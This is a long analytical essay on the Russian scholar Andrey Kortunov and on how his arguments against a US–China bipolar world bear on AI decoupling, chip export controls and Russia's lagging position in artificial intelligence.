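# Andrey Kortunov on US–China–Russia technological rivalry and Russia's position in AI

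## Who Kortunov is and what he has written on technology

Andrey Kortunov is a Russian historian and foreign-policy scholar. From 2011 to 2023 he ran the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank that the Russian state set up, and he still comments regularly on relations between Russia, China and the United States. He opposes dividing the world into one camp around Washington and another around Beijing. The issue now extends to technology, because the United States and China have been cutting the links between their high-tech industries, and Russia, by far the weakest of the three in this field, has to decide how closely to tie itself to Chinese technology. Kortunov has written a great deal about this rivalry but very little about the technology itself.

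### Career and institutions

Kortunov graduated in 1979 from MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains many of Russia's diplomats, and finished his postgraduate study in 1982 at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute for US and Canada Studies, according to Peking University's *Andrey Kortunov* (2024). His doctorate is in history. He worked at the institute until 1995, partly as deputy director. PIR Center's *Andrey Kortunov*, a profile by a Russian think tank on whose advisory board he has sat since 2003, adds internships at the Soviet embassies in London and Washington and teaching at Berkeley. The Wilson Center's *Andrey Kortunov* notes that he also taught Russian foreign policy at the University of Miami and held a post at Lewis & Clark College in Oregon. KCRW's *Andrey Kortunov*, a guest page of a Californian radio station, describes him as a former foreign-policy adviser to President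 Boris Yeltsin. His career is that of an America specialist with long Western ties, and none of it is technical.

RIAC goes back to a presidential decree of 2 February 2010. RIAC's *General Information* describes the council as a non-profit "academic and diplomatic think tank" and a link between the state, scholars, business and civil society. The state is the most influential of these partners. Interkomitet's *Russian Council on Foreign Affairs* lists the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Education and Science among the founders, alongside the Academy of Sciences, the main industrialists' union and the Interfax news agency. When President Dmitri Medvedev announced the council, Ćwiek-Karpowicz (2010) reported in *Development of Public Diplomacy in Russia* that most of its money would come from the federal budget and that the Foreign Ministry would be involved in its charter and governing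 bodies. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov chairs its board of trustees, and RIAC's *Member Comments* still gave him that title in December 2025. For RIAC's tenth anniversary, he wrote warmly of his ministry's "close relations" with it. So RIAC has more room for debate than a ministry department would, but it is not an independent institute.

In 2023 Kortunov stepped down as director general and became academic director. Sources disagree about when he left the second post. PIR Center gives 2025, while *Participant Biographies*, from a conference held by the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, gives 2024. Peking University still introduced him as academic director on 29 November 2024, so the two dates may be only weeks apart. He remains a member of RIAC. In October 2026 *Андрей Кортунов*, his guest page at the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, presented him as an expert of the Valdai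 Discussion Club. RIAC's website now describes him the same way, even on articles from his years as director.

The Valdai Club is at least as close to power as RIAC. Vedomosti's *Зачем экспертам и руководству России дискуссионный клуб «Валдай»* (2026), a Russian business daily's article on the club's purpose, describes a forum where officials meet Russian analysts and friendly foreign ones, with few guests from the West. President Vladimir Putin takes part in its annual meeting. During the 2026 session, Теляшев's *Помощник президента РФ* (2026) quoted Putin's aide Andrei Fursenko as saying that Putin uses the meeting to hear proposals as well as questions.

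### The invasion of Ukraine and what followed

Kortunov did not expect Russia to launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In RIAC's *This is Not How Putin Would Invade*, an interview with the state broadcaster RT shortly before the war, he discussed why Putin was unlikely to attack. Ten days before the invasion, in *It's a chain reaction* (2022), published by the Russian news site Meduza, he interpreted the departure of foreign embassies from Kyiv as a sign of nervousness. Meduza summarized his view as being that a full invasion was unlikely but not impossible. Three weeks into the war, Timofeev (2022) wrote in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen* that other analysts in Russia and abroad had also thought the operation extremely unlikely.

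In the first days of March 2022, Kortunov told Sky News that he was "depressed" and "embarrassed" by Russia's invasion of Ukraine and convinced that the consequences would be "substantial" (*Ukraine invasion Russian foreign policy adviser depressed by Kremlin's actions*, 2022). In the same interview, quoted by the US website Moguldom, he said he was "shocked" because he had long thought an operation "not plausible". On the seventh day of the fighting, he called a ceasefire a "top priority", according to the Daily Express' *'Russians are depressed' Putin haemorrhaging allies as Kremlin adviser denounces war*.

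The British press called him a "Kremlin adviser", which overstates his influence. Sky's article, as excerpted in Johnson's Russia List's *Ukraine invasion*, placed him on a panel of experts who advise the Kremlin and said he had defended its actions in the past. But it also reported that Putin had narrowed his circle to generals and spies and had shut out people like Kortunov, who favoured closer ties with the outside world. Kortunov knew officials, but the decision to invade Ukraine still surprised him. His recommendations are therefore a poor guide to what Moscow will do.

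His sharpest published words on the war appeared that May in *The Economist*. Russia Matters' *Andrey Kortunov Offers 3 Scenarios for the End of the War* (2022) quotes him calling it a "horrendous fratricidal military confrontation". He described three possible endings. A decisive Russian defeat would restore something like the unipolar moment, when American dominance was unrivalled, and leave the West freer to deal with China. An imperfect settlement would postpone the contest between the Russian and Ukrainian models of society. A war that dragged on through broken ceasefires would erode global and regional institutions. He preferred the settlement, and hoped that humankind would not let "Ukraine's sacrifices go to waste".

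Two days after that article, the *Global Times*, an English-language Chinese daily from the publishing house of the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, ran a column by Kortunov. Its headline blamed the "relentless push to expand NATO" for an "ill-fated attempt to restore a unipolar world", and according to its summary, Russia must prepare for a long confrontation with a united West. Both pieces express worry about the return of American dominance. The British magazine article also expresses horror at the war, which is absent from the *Global Times* headline and summary. His 2022 RIAC working paper on the war's global effects, Kortunov (2022), falls between the two in tone. It uses the neutral word "conflict" but opens with World Bank estimates that Ukraine's economy would shrink by 45.1% that year and Russia's by 11.2%.

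By then open dissent had become dangerous in Russia. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread what the authorities regard as false information about the army. Arkady Dvorkovich, head of the Skolkovo technology foundation near Moscow, left his post the same month after criticising the war. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that a senior figure in the ruling party had accused him of acting in "the enemy's interests", and that Putin had denounced "national traitors" in a speech the same week. Kortunov kept his job until 2023. The headlines and summaries of his later *Global Times* columns contain nothing like the language he used to Sky or in *The Economist*.

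### The *Global Times* column

Global Times' author page for Andrey Kortunov lists 48 pieces, published from July 2020 to October 2024. Eighteen appeared in the 20 months before the invasion of Ukraine. None appeared between 12 February and 22 May 2022, but he then published 30 in 30 months, missing only December 2023. He was already writing for Chinese readers nearly every month before the war, so this work did not begin as a Western-oriented scholar's response to losing other outlets because of it. In his first column there, he asked whether the confrontation between China and the United States served Russia's interests.

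The war seems to have changed the rest of his audience. PIR Center now highlights two outlets he writes for, Russia's *Izvestia* and China's *Global Times*. India's NatStrat also has an author page for him, and he has been a guest at conferences in Beijing. But the Asan Institute in South Korea, a US ally, also had him as a speaker on north-east Asia after he left his RIAC post.

More than a dozen of the headlines criticize the United States or its allies, over issues including tariffs, Taiwan, NATO, Covid, the Summit for Democracy and the war on terror. None criticizes China or the Kremlin. Several defend the partnership between Moscow and Beijing, including one that defends it against the claim that Russia has become the junior partner.

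This is unsurprising, since an editor at a party newspaper is unlikely to run an attack on Chinese policy, and a scholar working in Russia who attacks his own government's war risks prosecution. Kortunov may believe what he writes in the *Global Times*, but a reader learns little from his praise of the partnership there, because the paper was unlikely to print anything else. His remarks carry more weight when they are awkward for one of the two governments, as when he grants that Russia is short of material resources. The Russian government shares his opposition to a bipolar world, so he risks nothing by expressing it, and that view is better judged by the reasons he gives.

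### What he has said about AI and technology

One web search in Russian and another in English found no article by Kortunov devoted to AI. Neither search systematically covered *Izvestia*, *Kommersant*, *China Daily*, the Valdai Club's site or the Chinese outlets CGTN and Guancha, and one of those archives may well contain a column or passing remark on the subject. Among the 48 *Global Times* pieces, no headline or summary mentions AI, chips or digital technology, except for a smartphone with a weak battery, used in May 2023 as a metaphor for Joe Biden's foreign policy.

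What does exist touches technology from the side:

- December 2020: Zhao and Kortunov (2020), in *The Coming Bipolarity and Its Implications*, an essay with the Chinese scholar Zhao Huasheng, mentions the breaking of global technological chains as one cost of a US–China confrontation, the thin technological ties between Russia and the United States, and the risk of technological disasters.
- February 2024: a *Global Times* column on space calls for a "Star Trek path" of cooperation and rejects a "Star Wars" one.
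- June 2024: a column on American tariffs urges Washington to adopt a long-term strategy of re-industrialisation.
- July 2024: a column on icebreakers doubts that the West has the resources or the will for a large-scale race with Moscow and Beijing.
- July 2025: at the World Peace Forum in Beijing he named nuclear non-proliferation, the demilitarisation of space and a Eurasian security system as matters for which Russia and China share responsibility. AI does not come up in the remarks that TASS's *Russia-China relations serve as pillar of global stability* reported.

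The last item is the most telling of the five. Kortunov kept to the older agenda of arms control and regional security in his survey of what the two countries should manage together, although AI was a standing topic of great-power diplomacy by the summer of 2025.

RIAC published work on AI while Kortunov ran it. *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* (Карелов, Карлюк and colleagues, 2018), a RIAC working paper, examines the international and social consequences of AI; Kortunov is not among its five authors. Anastasia Tolstukhina, who headed the council's technology-policy programme, interviewed Maxim Fedorov, a vice-president of the Skoltech university, about AI ethics and the threat of an "AI dictatorship" (Fedorov and Tolstukhina). An AI project page at RIAC gathers further analysis, including a judgement that Russia cannot aspire to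 global leadership while it lags in very large neural networks. The most likely explanation for Kortunov's silence on AI is that colleagues with technical knowledge covered it while he covered the great powers.

This limits what anyone can attribute to him. He has no known position on export controls for AI chips, Chinese models in Russian ministries or who should write the rules for AI. His positions on economic interdependence, blocs and Russia's place between larger powers have implications for AI, though he may not have drawn them himself.

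### The terms of the argument

Technological decoupling is the deliberate cutting of trade, investment, research and supply links in advanced technology between rival states. The Valdai Discussion Club (2023) described what has happened between the United States and China as decoupling, despite their deep interdependence. It considered Made in China 2025 a pivotal event on the Chinese side. Beijing launched that strategy in 2015 to build up domestic innovation and depend less on foreign technology and investment.

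A technology bloc is a group of states that share suppliers, standards and rules for technology and restrict exchange with a rival group. Decoupling can involve only two countries, but blocs form when third countries have to take a side, for instance because buying one power's equipment shuts them out of the other's market.

Bipolarity means an international order that two powers dominate, here the United States and China. These powers can be hostile or cooperate. Multipolarity, which Russian officials also call polycentrism, means an order with several centres of power, and it is the stated aim of Russian foreign policy. Multilateralism means conducting relations through rules and institutions that take into account the interests of all the states concerned, large and small.

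Zhao and Kortunov distinguish multipolarity, which describes how power is distributed, from multilateralism, which describes how states behave. People often confuse the two. If five great powers divided the market for advanced chips among themselves and gave other countries no say, the world would be multipolar but not multilateral. A world dominated by two powers could still be multilateral if they settled technical standards in a body where small states have a vote.

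## Why he opposes a division into two technology blocs

Kortunov thinks that a world of two blocs would harm everyone more than the Cold War did and would leave the main problems of the century unsolved. He made this case most fully in the 2020 essay he wrote with Zhao Huasheng, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. The argument is a joint one, but the part on Russia uses the first person singular once, which suggests that Kortunov drafted it.

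### Three forms of bipolarity

Zhao and Kortunov distinguish three meanings of bipolarity. Structural bipolarity means that two countries have far more material resources than any other. Political bipolarity concerns how the two behave, for instance whether they govern the world jointly or confront each other. Value bipolarity also requires a clash of value systems. By this last definition, which they associate with the West, the United States and the Soviet Union formed a truly bipolar system, but Britain and the United States around 1900 did not, because they had similar values.

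They think political bipolarity rests on material strength, but that the two powers still choose how to behave. Either power can start a confrontation alone, but both must agree to cooperate.

Neither author has applied this scheme to AI, but it fits fairly well. AI is close to bipolar in structure. McGuire (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated in its technical paper that the model was three to six months behind the leaders. The leaders were American, and V4's closest rivals were Chinese. The two poles are also entangled in a way the Soviet and American economies never were, since US officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips from Nvidia, an American firm.

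Washington restricts what China can buy, but many other countries still use technology from both sides. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models. GIGA, a German research institute, described schools and farms in Africa using one of them in 2025. A university there could run a Chinese model on American chips.

Shared values are the weakest explanation for the division into blocs. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed large AI chip deals on a tour of the Gulf monarchies, which are no closer to liberal democracy than many states that buy from China. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) treated those deals as part of a shift from containing China to forming blocs.

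### The reasons against accepting a split

Zhao and Kortunov acknowledge the arguments for a division into two blocs. The Soviet–American standoff arguably kept the peace for forty years, and a world divided in two may be better than one with no order. Some Russian analysts go further and see the split as the latest round in an eternal contest between land and sea powers. In their view, Moscow can only try to keep the contest within safe limits.

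The authors answer that rigid determinism, whether religious, ethnic, economic or geographical, has always failed to predict how societies and international relations change. This argument is good against theories about land and sea but much weaker against a forecast based on chip production or research budgets, especially since the authors themselves regard material strength as the foundation of political bipolarity. They also deny that the Cold War was stable. It brought regional wars and an unprecedented arms race, and several times the world came very close to nuclear war.

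They also argue that the Cold War blocs rested on an ideological divide between capitalism and communism that no longer exists, and they doubt that nationalism or religious fundamentalism could replace it. But the Gulf deals suggest that a technology bloc can form without an ideology, as long as a supplier can attach conditions to its sales and customers accept them.

They then argue that the great powers now face the same threats: terrorism, organised crime, climate change, financial instability and technological disasters. Rival states do not cause most of these, so an alliance against a rival does nothing to reduce them. Later events weakened this part of the essay the most, because Russia invaded Ukraine fifteen months after it appeared, and a great power was again the main threat to its neighbours. AI fits the argument only in part. An accident with a powerful AI system could harm everyone,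 but much of the American concern is about how the Chinese military could use the technology, which is a traditional threat from a rival state.

The last argument, about interdependence, matters most for technology. The Soviet bloc traded little with the West, and neither needed the other to develop. Today the two sides depend on each other to an unprecedented degree, so separating them would cost far more. Kortunov had made a similar point in the *Global Times* in July 2020, writing that the United States would be the first to suffer if China stopped driving the world economy.

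Zhao and Kortunov's essay is best read as a case for resisting a trend they could already see, rather than a prediction that the split will be avoided. They expected President Joe Biden to push the world closer to bipolarity. They also granted that the leaders of the two new poles could expect some tactical gains, which largely explains why a government might choose a division that is bad for the world as a whole.

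Kortunov had criticized the same trend inside Russia in a 2019 article. He argued that Russian officials still spoke of a multipolar world but increasingly described it as the Soviets had, as a struggle between two camps. He listed seven versions of this struggle then in circulation, including order against chaos, North against South, and the United States against everyone else. He saw the fashionable phrase "collective West" as a clear sign that the Soviet mentality had returned.

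Kortunov also objected to multipolarity because it would reserve special rights for the strong. He preferred a multilateral order with extra guarantees for the weak. By that standard, adding a third, Russian-led technology bloc would not solve the problem.

### His argument after the invasion

By May 2022 Kortunov himself was writing of a "Collective West", in his *Global Times* column on NATO expansion. The war had given him reason to use the term, because the United States, Europe and their Asian allies had agreed on sanctions faster than most people expected.

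That year Kortunov also came closest to describing a technology bloc, in *A New Western Cohesion and World Order*, an essay also issued as a RIAC working paper. He expected Western states to align their export controls against China and Russia. He foresaw new research consortia in AI, space and biotechnology, most of them under American corporations, and a joint effort to keep control of technical standards for automated industry. New supply chains would put national security ahead of commercial efficiency, and deep integration between Western and Chinese high-tech companies would become even less likely. This was a large concession, since he had stressed the cost of separation two years earlier. He still argued that cutting China off would become steadily more expensive for the West and would eventually strain its unity, but this was a weaker form of his earlier argument.

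He expected that unity to weaken within years rather than decades. In a parallel text for RIAC, he named the victory of a "new Trump" in 2024 as a possible trigger. He therefore advised Moscow to form temporary coalitions around specific tasks, rather than try to build a broad anti-Western alliance or present BRICS, the group founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China, as an anti-Western project.

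Trump won in 2024, and the following April he imposed tariffs on almost every country. In *Can U.S. new tariffs trigger structural changes in global economy?* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Kortunov said that the collective West was crumbling and that this served Russia's immediate interests. He also warned that protectionism would make the major powers less willing to cooperate on AI governance. His forecast about Western unity has held up well so far on trade. Chip controls are a separate matter, because a government can dispute U.S. tariffs and still refuse to sell chipmaking machines to China.

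The same distinction limits his June 2024 column on tariffs. He argued that the world economy is not a zero-sum game and that American companies forced out of China would mostly move to third countries rather than return home. He mentioned computer chips only as one of the goods on which Biden had raised tariffs that May. The argument works against tariffs, whose purpose is to bring production and jobs back. Export controls, however, are meant to slow China down, and they can do so even if no factory returns to the United States.

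The web searches mentioned earlier missed a column on AI that Kortunov published in the *Global Times* in March 2025, a month after the AI Action Summit in Paris. In it he takes a position, though a modest one, on the rules for AI. He rejected as "simplistic" the idea that AI is a contest between the United States and China in which everyone else picks a side. Sixty-one countries, including China, India, France and Japan, had signed the summit's declaration, while the United States and Britain had refused. He concluded that the real dividing line ran between the "Anglo-Saxon world" and the rest.

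His own list of signatories includes Australia and Canada, which contradicts that conclusion. The declaration was also easy to sign, since it committed countries to little more than keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Japan signed it, but Tolstukhina of RIAC counts Japan and the Netherlands among the allies whose coordination with Washington helps the United States in the technology race, so a country can side with Beijing on a declaration and with Washington on chips. Kortunov showed that AI diplomacy is not bipolar, but his column does not cover the distribution of chips and models, where bipolarity is strongest.

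He proposed small, voluntary steps: more openness from governments and companies about their AI plans, dialogue among experts, and public oversight. He also wanted interfaces that combine the leading models, so that users could treat GPT-4 and DeepSeek as complementary and use each to correct the other's bias. American policy was already moving toward separation. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China Decoupling in AI* (2025), a US lawmaker had proposed a bill to decouple American AI from China, and Georgia's public university system had banned DeepSeek.

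Kortunov argues more broadly that the West should stop being the only source of rules. In October 2024, before the BRICS summit in Kazan, Russia, he urged the group to turn from a "club", where members talk, into a "global lab" that produces norms and models for others to adopt. His examples were terrorism, the green transition, finance and food security, but not AI. BRICS has since taken up AI, and in 2025 GIGA described the group as presenting itself as a counterweight to the technological dominance of rich countries.

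Kortunov admitted that a larger BRICS would find it harder to agree on anything, and later assessments support this. Kovsh (2026), in *BRICS, China and Russia*, found that expansion had deepened disagreements over the group's purpose. Carnegie (2024) argued, more damagingly, that since the invasion of Ukraine BRICS had come to look like a club of Russia's allies against the West. If that is right, a BRICS laboratory for AI rules could help to build the second bloc that Kortunov wants to prevent. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, is a better model for his purpose. According to the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026), it works with Washington on compatible technical standards and with Beijing on China's global AI governance initiative, and has more influence over AI rules than its technology alone would give it.

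### Whether the cost of separation prevents it

US technology controls on China are the hardest test of the interdependence argument. They began in earnest when the first Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, describes nearly a decade of growing pressure since then, up to reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models. Wei and Zhan wrote on a University of Manchester blog in 2025 that Washington concentrates on advanced chips, the machines that make them and the software for designing them, because AI developers cannot train large models without such chips.

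Tolstukhina observed in 2023 that this conflict broke out when the two economies were at their most interdependent. By her figures, Nvidia had almost 95 per cent of the Chinese market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, while China met only 16 per cent of its own demand for chips in 2020, against a target of 40 per cent. Nvidia had much to lose from a break, but China had no adequate substitute. Such unequal dependence gives the stronger side leverage as well as a reason for restraint, which helps to explain why the conflict broke out when it did. Zhao and Kortunov treated interdependence mainly as a cost that both sides share and gave too little weight to its use as leverage.

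Ivan Timofeev, now RIAC's director general, saw more clearly how Washington could limit the burden of confronting China. Writing around the time of the 2020 US election, he predicted a "selective" bipolarity, limited to critical sectors such as telecommunications. In his view, the United States could assemble "a coalition of sanctions, not a coalition of war", and European governments could join it without taking orders from Washington or risking a fight. He also warned that selective rivalry can suddenly become total. Developments in chips have followed his account more closely than that of the 2020 essay, which considered the burden of a full-scale confrontation but not of a narrow one.

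Cost has still influenced the controls. In August 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In *Divergence without divorce*, a *China Daily* opinion article, Chen and Chen (2025) took this as evidence that no clean technological break was coming. A government that cared only about denying China chips would not have taken a share of the sales. Kortunov's argument therefore explains the gaps in the controls better than the controls themselves.

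Analysts disagree about what the controls have achieved. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said in April 2026 that they had helped secure an American lead of about seven months. He noted that DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer its best V4 model to most customers. He wanted Washington to close the loopholes and extend the lead to years. His colleague Michael Horowitz thought the size of the lead was the wrong measure. V4 cost a quarter as much as American competitors or less, and users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, already downloaded more Chinese models than American ones. Neither cited the cost to American companies as a reason to relax the controls.

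Years of restrictions have produced a lead of only some months, and some of the harm to the United States may come later, as Kortunov warned in 2022. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. If other Chinese developers do the same, Nvidia could permanently lose a market it once held almost entirely, and Washington would lose the leverage that came with it.

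Russia is in a much weaker position than China here because it lacks the economic interdependence with the United States that makes China expensive to cut off. In their 2020 essay, Zhao and Kortunov wrote that many people in Washington would find Russia a more convenient opponent, because the US and Russian economies hardly depend on each other and a confrontation would cost little. Kortunov told CGTN in 2025 that sanctions since 2014 had reduced US–Russian trade to almost nothing.

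## Russia's lag and whether strategy can make up for it

Russia is far weaker in material terms than the United States and China, the two powers it wants to deal with as an equal. In 2020 Zhao and Kortunov reported that people in Moscow still often place it beside them in "the top league of global politics". On this view, Russia makes up for its weakness by concentrating on specific foreign-policy goals, mobilising resources for them and keeping to a coherent long-term strategy. If that is right, Russia could hope to matter in AI without matching American or Chinese spending.

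### How far the authors accept the claim

Zhao and Kortunov do not endorse the idea that Russia's weakness can be offset. They attribute it to people in Moscow and qualify it with "allegedly." They state as fact that Russia has "a relative deficit of material resources" and is poorly prepared for a costly military competition with Washington. They also acknowledge that a state with great resources may lack the commitment to use them, which gives a determined weaker state an opening, but only until its rivals commit themselves.

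The claim was about foreign policy, and neither author applied it to AI. It is somewhat persuasive there, because a state can choose where to act. In 2015 Russia sent a fairly small air contingent to Syria and changed the course of the civil war there, while richer powers were unwilling to do more. AI developers have much less choice, because anyone who wants to train a leading model needs thousands of the same scarce chips, and usually more with each generation.

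### Kortunov on sanctions since 2022

In his May 2022 essay for *The Economist*, Kortunov wrote that Russia "can rely only on itself" and faced "increasingly painful sanctions". He also described Russian society as organised from the top down and Ukrainian society from the bottom up, and thought the war was testing both models. The claim that strategy can make up for Russia's lag depends on the top-down model working well.

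The Russian economy as a whole did better than Kortunov had feared. In an article for Guancha in the second half of 2024, he put the fall in output in 2022 at 2.5%, far less than the 11.2% forecast in his working paper, and growth in 2023 at 3.6%. He credited high energy prices, but also the "high degree of professionalism" of the government and the central bank, and the speed with which Russia redirected its trade to China, India and Turkey. This is the best evidence in his own writing for the claim that strategy can make up for Russia's lag.

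Kortunov was more cautious about technology. He called the sanctions on high-tech industries the "most controversial" kind. They had immediately hurt car and aircraft makers, but he considered their long-term effect uncertain. He noted that Russia had adapted quickly, especially in defence, but that experts disagreed about whether this could last. Optimists expected import substitution and more state support for research to transform the economy, while pessimists thought the growth might run out between 2025 and 2027. Kortunov did not take a side, but he acknowledged that Russian productivity was well behind that of the most advanced countries and that Russia had little experience of the cross-border production chains on which high-tech trade increasingly depends.

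He named electronics, optics and aerospace among the targeted industries, but not AI. His March 2025 column on AI discusses the United States, China, the European Union and India but does not mention Russia.

### Where the three countries stand in AI

In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all American. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka calculated that month, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that it trailed the best closed models by about three months on benchmark scores. The gap depends on the task. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

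Russia's best-known models are GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the search company Yandex. Estimates of how far Russia is behind differ widely. *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that industry leaders put the lag at about six months. In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, Mironenko's article for the independent news outlet The Bell, Valery Babushkin, who wrote a textbook on machine learning, estimated that Russia was already "about a generation and a half" behind and would fall further. A generation has no fixed length, but the six-month estimate is hard to believe because it would have put Russia roughly level with China and came from the industry itself.

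Usage also suggests a large gap. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a Carnegie commentary, the economist Kiselev (2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, above all the state sector. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport estimated that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. Rapoport wanted the state to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly, so the figure suited his argument. Even a much lower share would be striking in a country that restricts access to foreign models and promotes its own. Some Russian developers also build on Chinese models.

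The Russian scholars Pomozova and Litvak (2025) write that before 2020 observers described an AI race between the United States, China, the EU and Russia, but now mention only the United States and China. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, appeared in the Moscow journal *Russia in Global Affairs*.

### What the chip restrictions cut off

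Unlike most export controls, the American Foreign Direct Product Rule covers goods made and shipped outside the country that imposes it. As Re: Russia (2023) explained, a company in a third country that uses American technology to make its products needs a US licence before it ships them to Russia. Chipmakers everywhere rely on American software and technology for high-performance chips, so the rule covers almost all such chips worldwide. The United States had previously used the rule against a single company, Huawei, and in February 2022 applied it to a whole country for the first time.

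Urusov (2023), in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, traced the effects of sanctions on Russia's two designers of general-purpose processors, MCST, which makes the Elbrus line, and Baikal Electronics. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured nearly all their chips and stopped deliveries almost immediately after the invasion. In June 2022 Taiwan banned the export to Russia of any chip that runs faster than 25 megahertz, has more than 144 pins or processes 32 bits or more at a time. The ban covers nearly all modern chips, since even ordinary laptop processors run at more than a hundred times the 25-megahertz limit.

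Finding another manufacturer is difficult. Each factory has its own design rules, so adapting a chip for another factory takes almost as much work as designing it from scratch. British sanctions also prevent the British company ARM from granting the licences Baikal needs for its next processors. Chinese factories have a strong reason to refuse Russian orders, because in March 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to essentially shut down SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, if it supplied Russia. Russia's own factories can make microcontrollers and specialised military processors, but not modern server chips.

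Elbrus and Baikal processors are not designed for training large AI models. Developers mostly use Nvidia's graphics processors for that. *The Kremlin*, published by the Indian think tank Gateway House, says Russia lost these in 2022, along with Western software and access to capital markets. Some still arrive through "parallel imports", a government scheme that lets retailers import goods without the trademark owner's permission. Urusov found that the scheme kept ordinary computers on sale but was unlikely to fill the gap in servers. It is even less suited to AI, because a developer needs thousands of matching chips at an affordable price.

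Urusov expected the computing power available in Russia to keep shrinking. That may have been too gloomy, since bne IntelliNews described an AI industry expanding rapidly in 2025 despite a shortage of computing power. An internal report for the Russian government, which Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2022) described, warned of a longer and deeper recession and said the loss of Western technology could leave Russia a generation or two behind. By Kortunov's figures the economy was growing again within a year, so the warning about technology has proved more accurate. Russia could sell its oil to India instead of Europe, but it had nowhere else to buy the most advanced chips openly.

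### Money, people and a late start

Sanctions are only part of the reason Russia lags in AI. According to Mironenko, Russian companies began working seriously on language models only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. By then the war had made GPUs hard to obtain, and nobody had stockpiled them. Each could cost $30,000 to $40,000 before the extra expense of parallel imports. Developers also could not rent computing power from Western companies, which had left Russia.

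Sber greatly increased its spending, but Russia still lost developers. Several important members of Yandex's language-model team went to work abroad, some of them at OpenAI. One of Mironenko's sources said that skilled developers can live very well in Russia, but that the West offers more money and more satisfying work. Censorship also made Sber's GigaChat worse. Mironenko described its filter as so strict that the model was "simply unusable".

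Russia's late start is especially damaging to the claim that strategy can make up for its lag, because starting late was itself a failure of strategy. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019, more than two years before the restrictions, when its companies could still buy advanced chips. Persistence helps little if planners have not seen which technology will matter. Once the chips are out of reach, the government can order a state bank to pay for data centres, but it cannot make Nvidia supply the chips for them.

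Kiselev looks at the wider economy, where research and development spending has barely changed as a share of Russian GDP since 2010 and Russia scores poorly in an international index of competitiveness for talent. The lack of growth in that share is a problem for the optimists Kortunov described, who expected larger state support for research. Kiselev also compares each country's stock market value with its GDP. His figures are from 2020, so they don't reflect the effect of the war, but they show how little private capital Russian technology companies could draw on even before it.

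Kiselev blames Russia's institutions, arguing that weak property rights and courts discourage innovators, and that countries where a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation. He has a good example in Nebius, a company that Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power, which no company based in Russia could have done. But China is a problem for his theory, because power is highly concentrated there too, and Kiselev himself credits DeepSeek with changing the global economic landscape. China's size, capital and number of engineers must explain much of the difference between the two countries, and Russia cannot acquire those by reforming its courts or setting better priorities.

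### How a forecast from 2020 has fared

Russia was behind in AI well before the invasion. In *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, Konaev and Dunham (2020) judged that Russia trailed the United States and China in hardware, data, talent and investment. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko thought that Russia had "no chance of catching up" even if AI became its highest priority, but that in favourable conditions it could become a serious player and lead in certain areas.

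| Indicator, around 2020 | United States | China | Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers in the world's top 500 | 117 | 228 | 3 | Carnegie Endowment |
| AI start-ups | 6,903 | 1,013 | 168 | Carnegie Endowment |
| Stock market value as a share of GDP | 195% | 80% | 45% | Kiselev |

Sber drew up a plan for the government with 244 billion roubles of AI spending through 2024, about $3.3 billion at the time. That was comparable to Germany's plans, but the US government allocated $4.9 billion to AI research in 2020 alone.

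The first half of the forecast has held, but the favourable conditions for the second half never came. Markotkin and Chernenko saw skilled specialists and large technology companies as Russia's main advantages, and the war drove many of the specialists abroad and cut the companies off from suppliers and customers. The national strategy promised a significantly stronger position by 2024. In July of that year, The Moscow Times' *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2024) still called Russia a laggard, despite "intense focus from senior leadership" and heavy state investment. The claim that strategy can make up for Russia's lag relies on attention from the top and mobilised money, and in AI these were not enough.

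### Putin's goals and the case for niches

In 2017 President Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world". His aims now sound more modest. The Russian state media report *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (Sputnik, 2026) covers his speech at Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026, where he called for the use of AI throughout the economy and a revised national strategy extending to 2036. He wanted Russia to set the requirements for its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. He also ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants to supply AI. He said Russia must never be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops.

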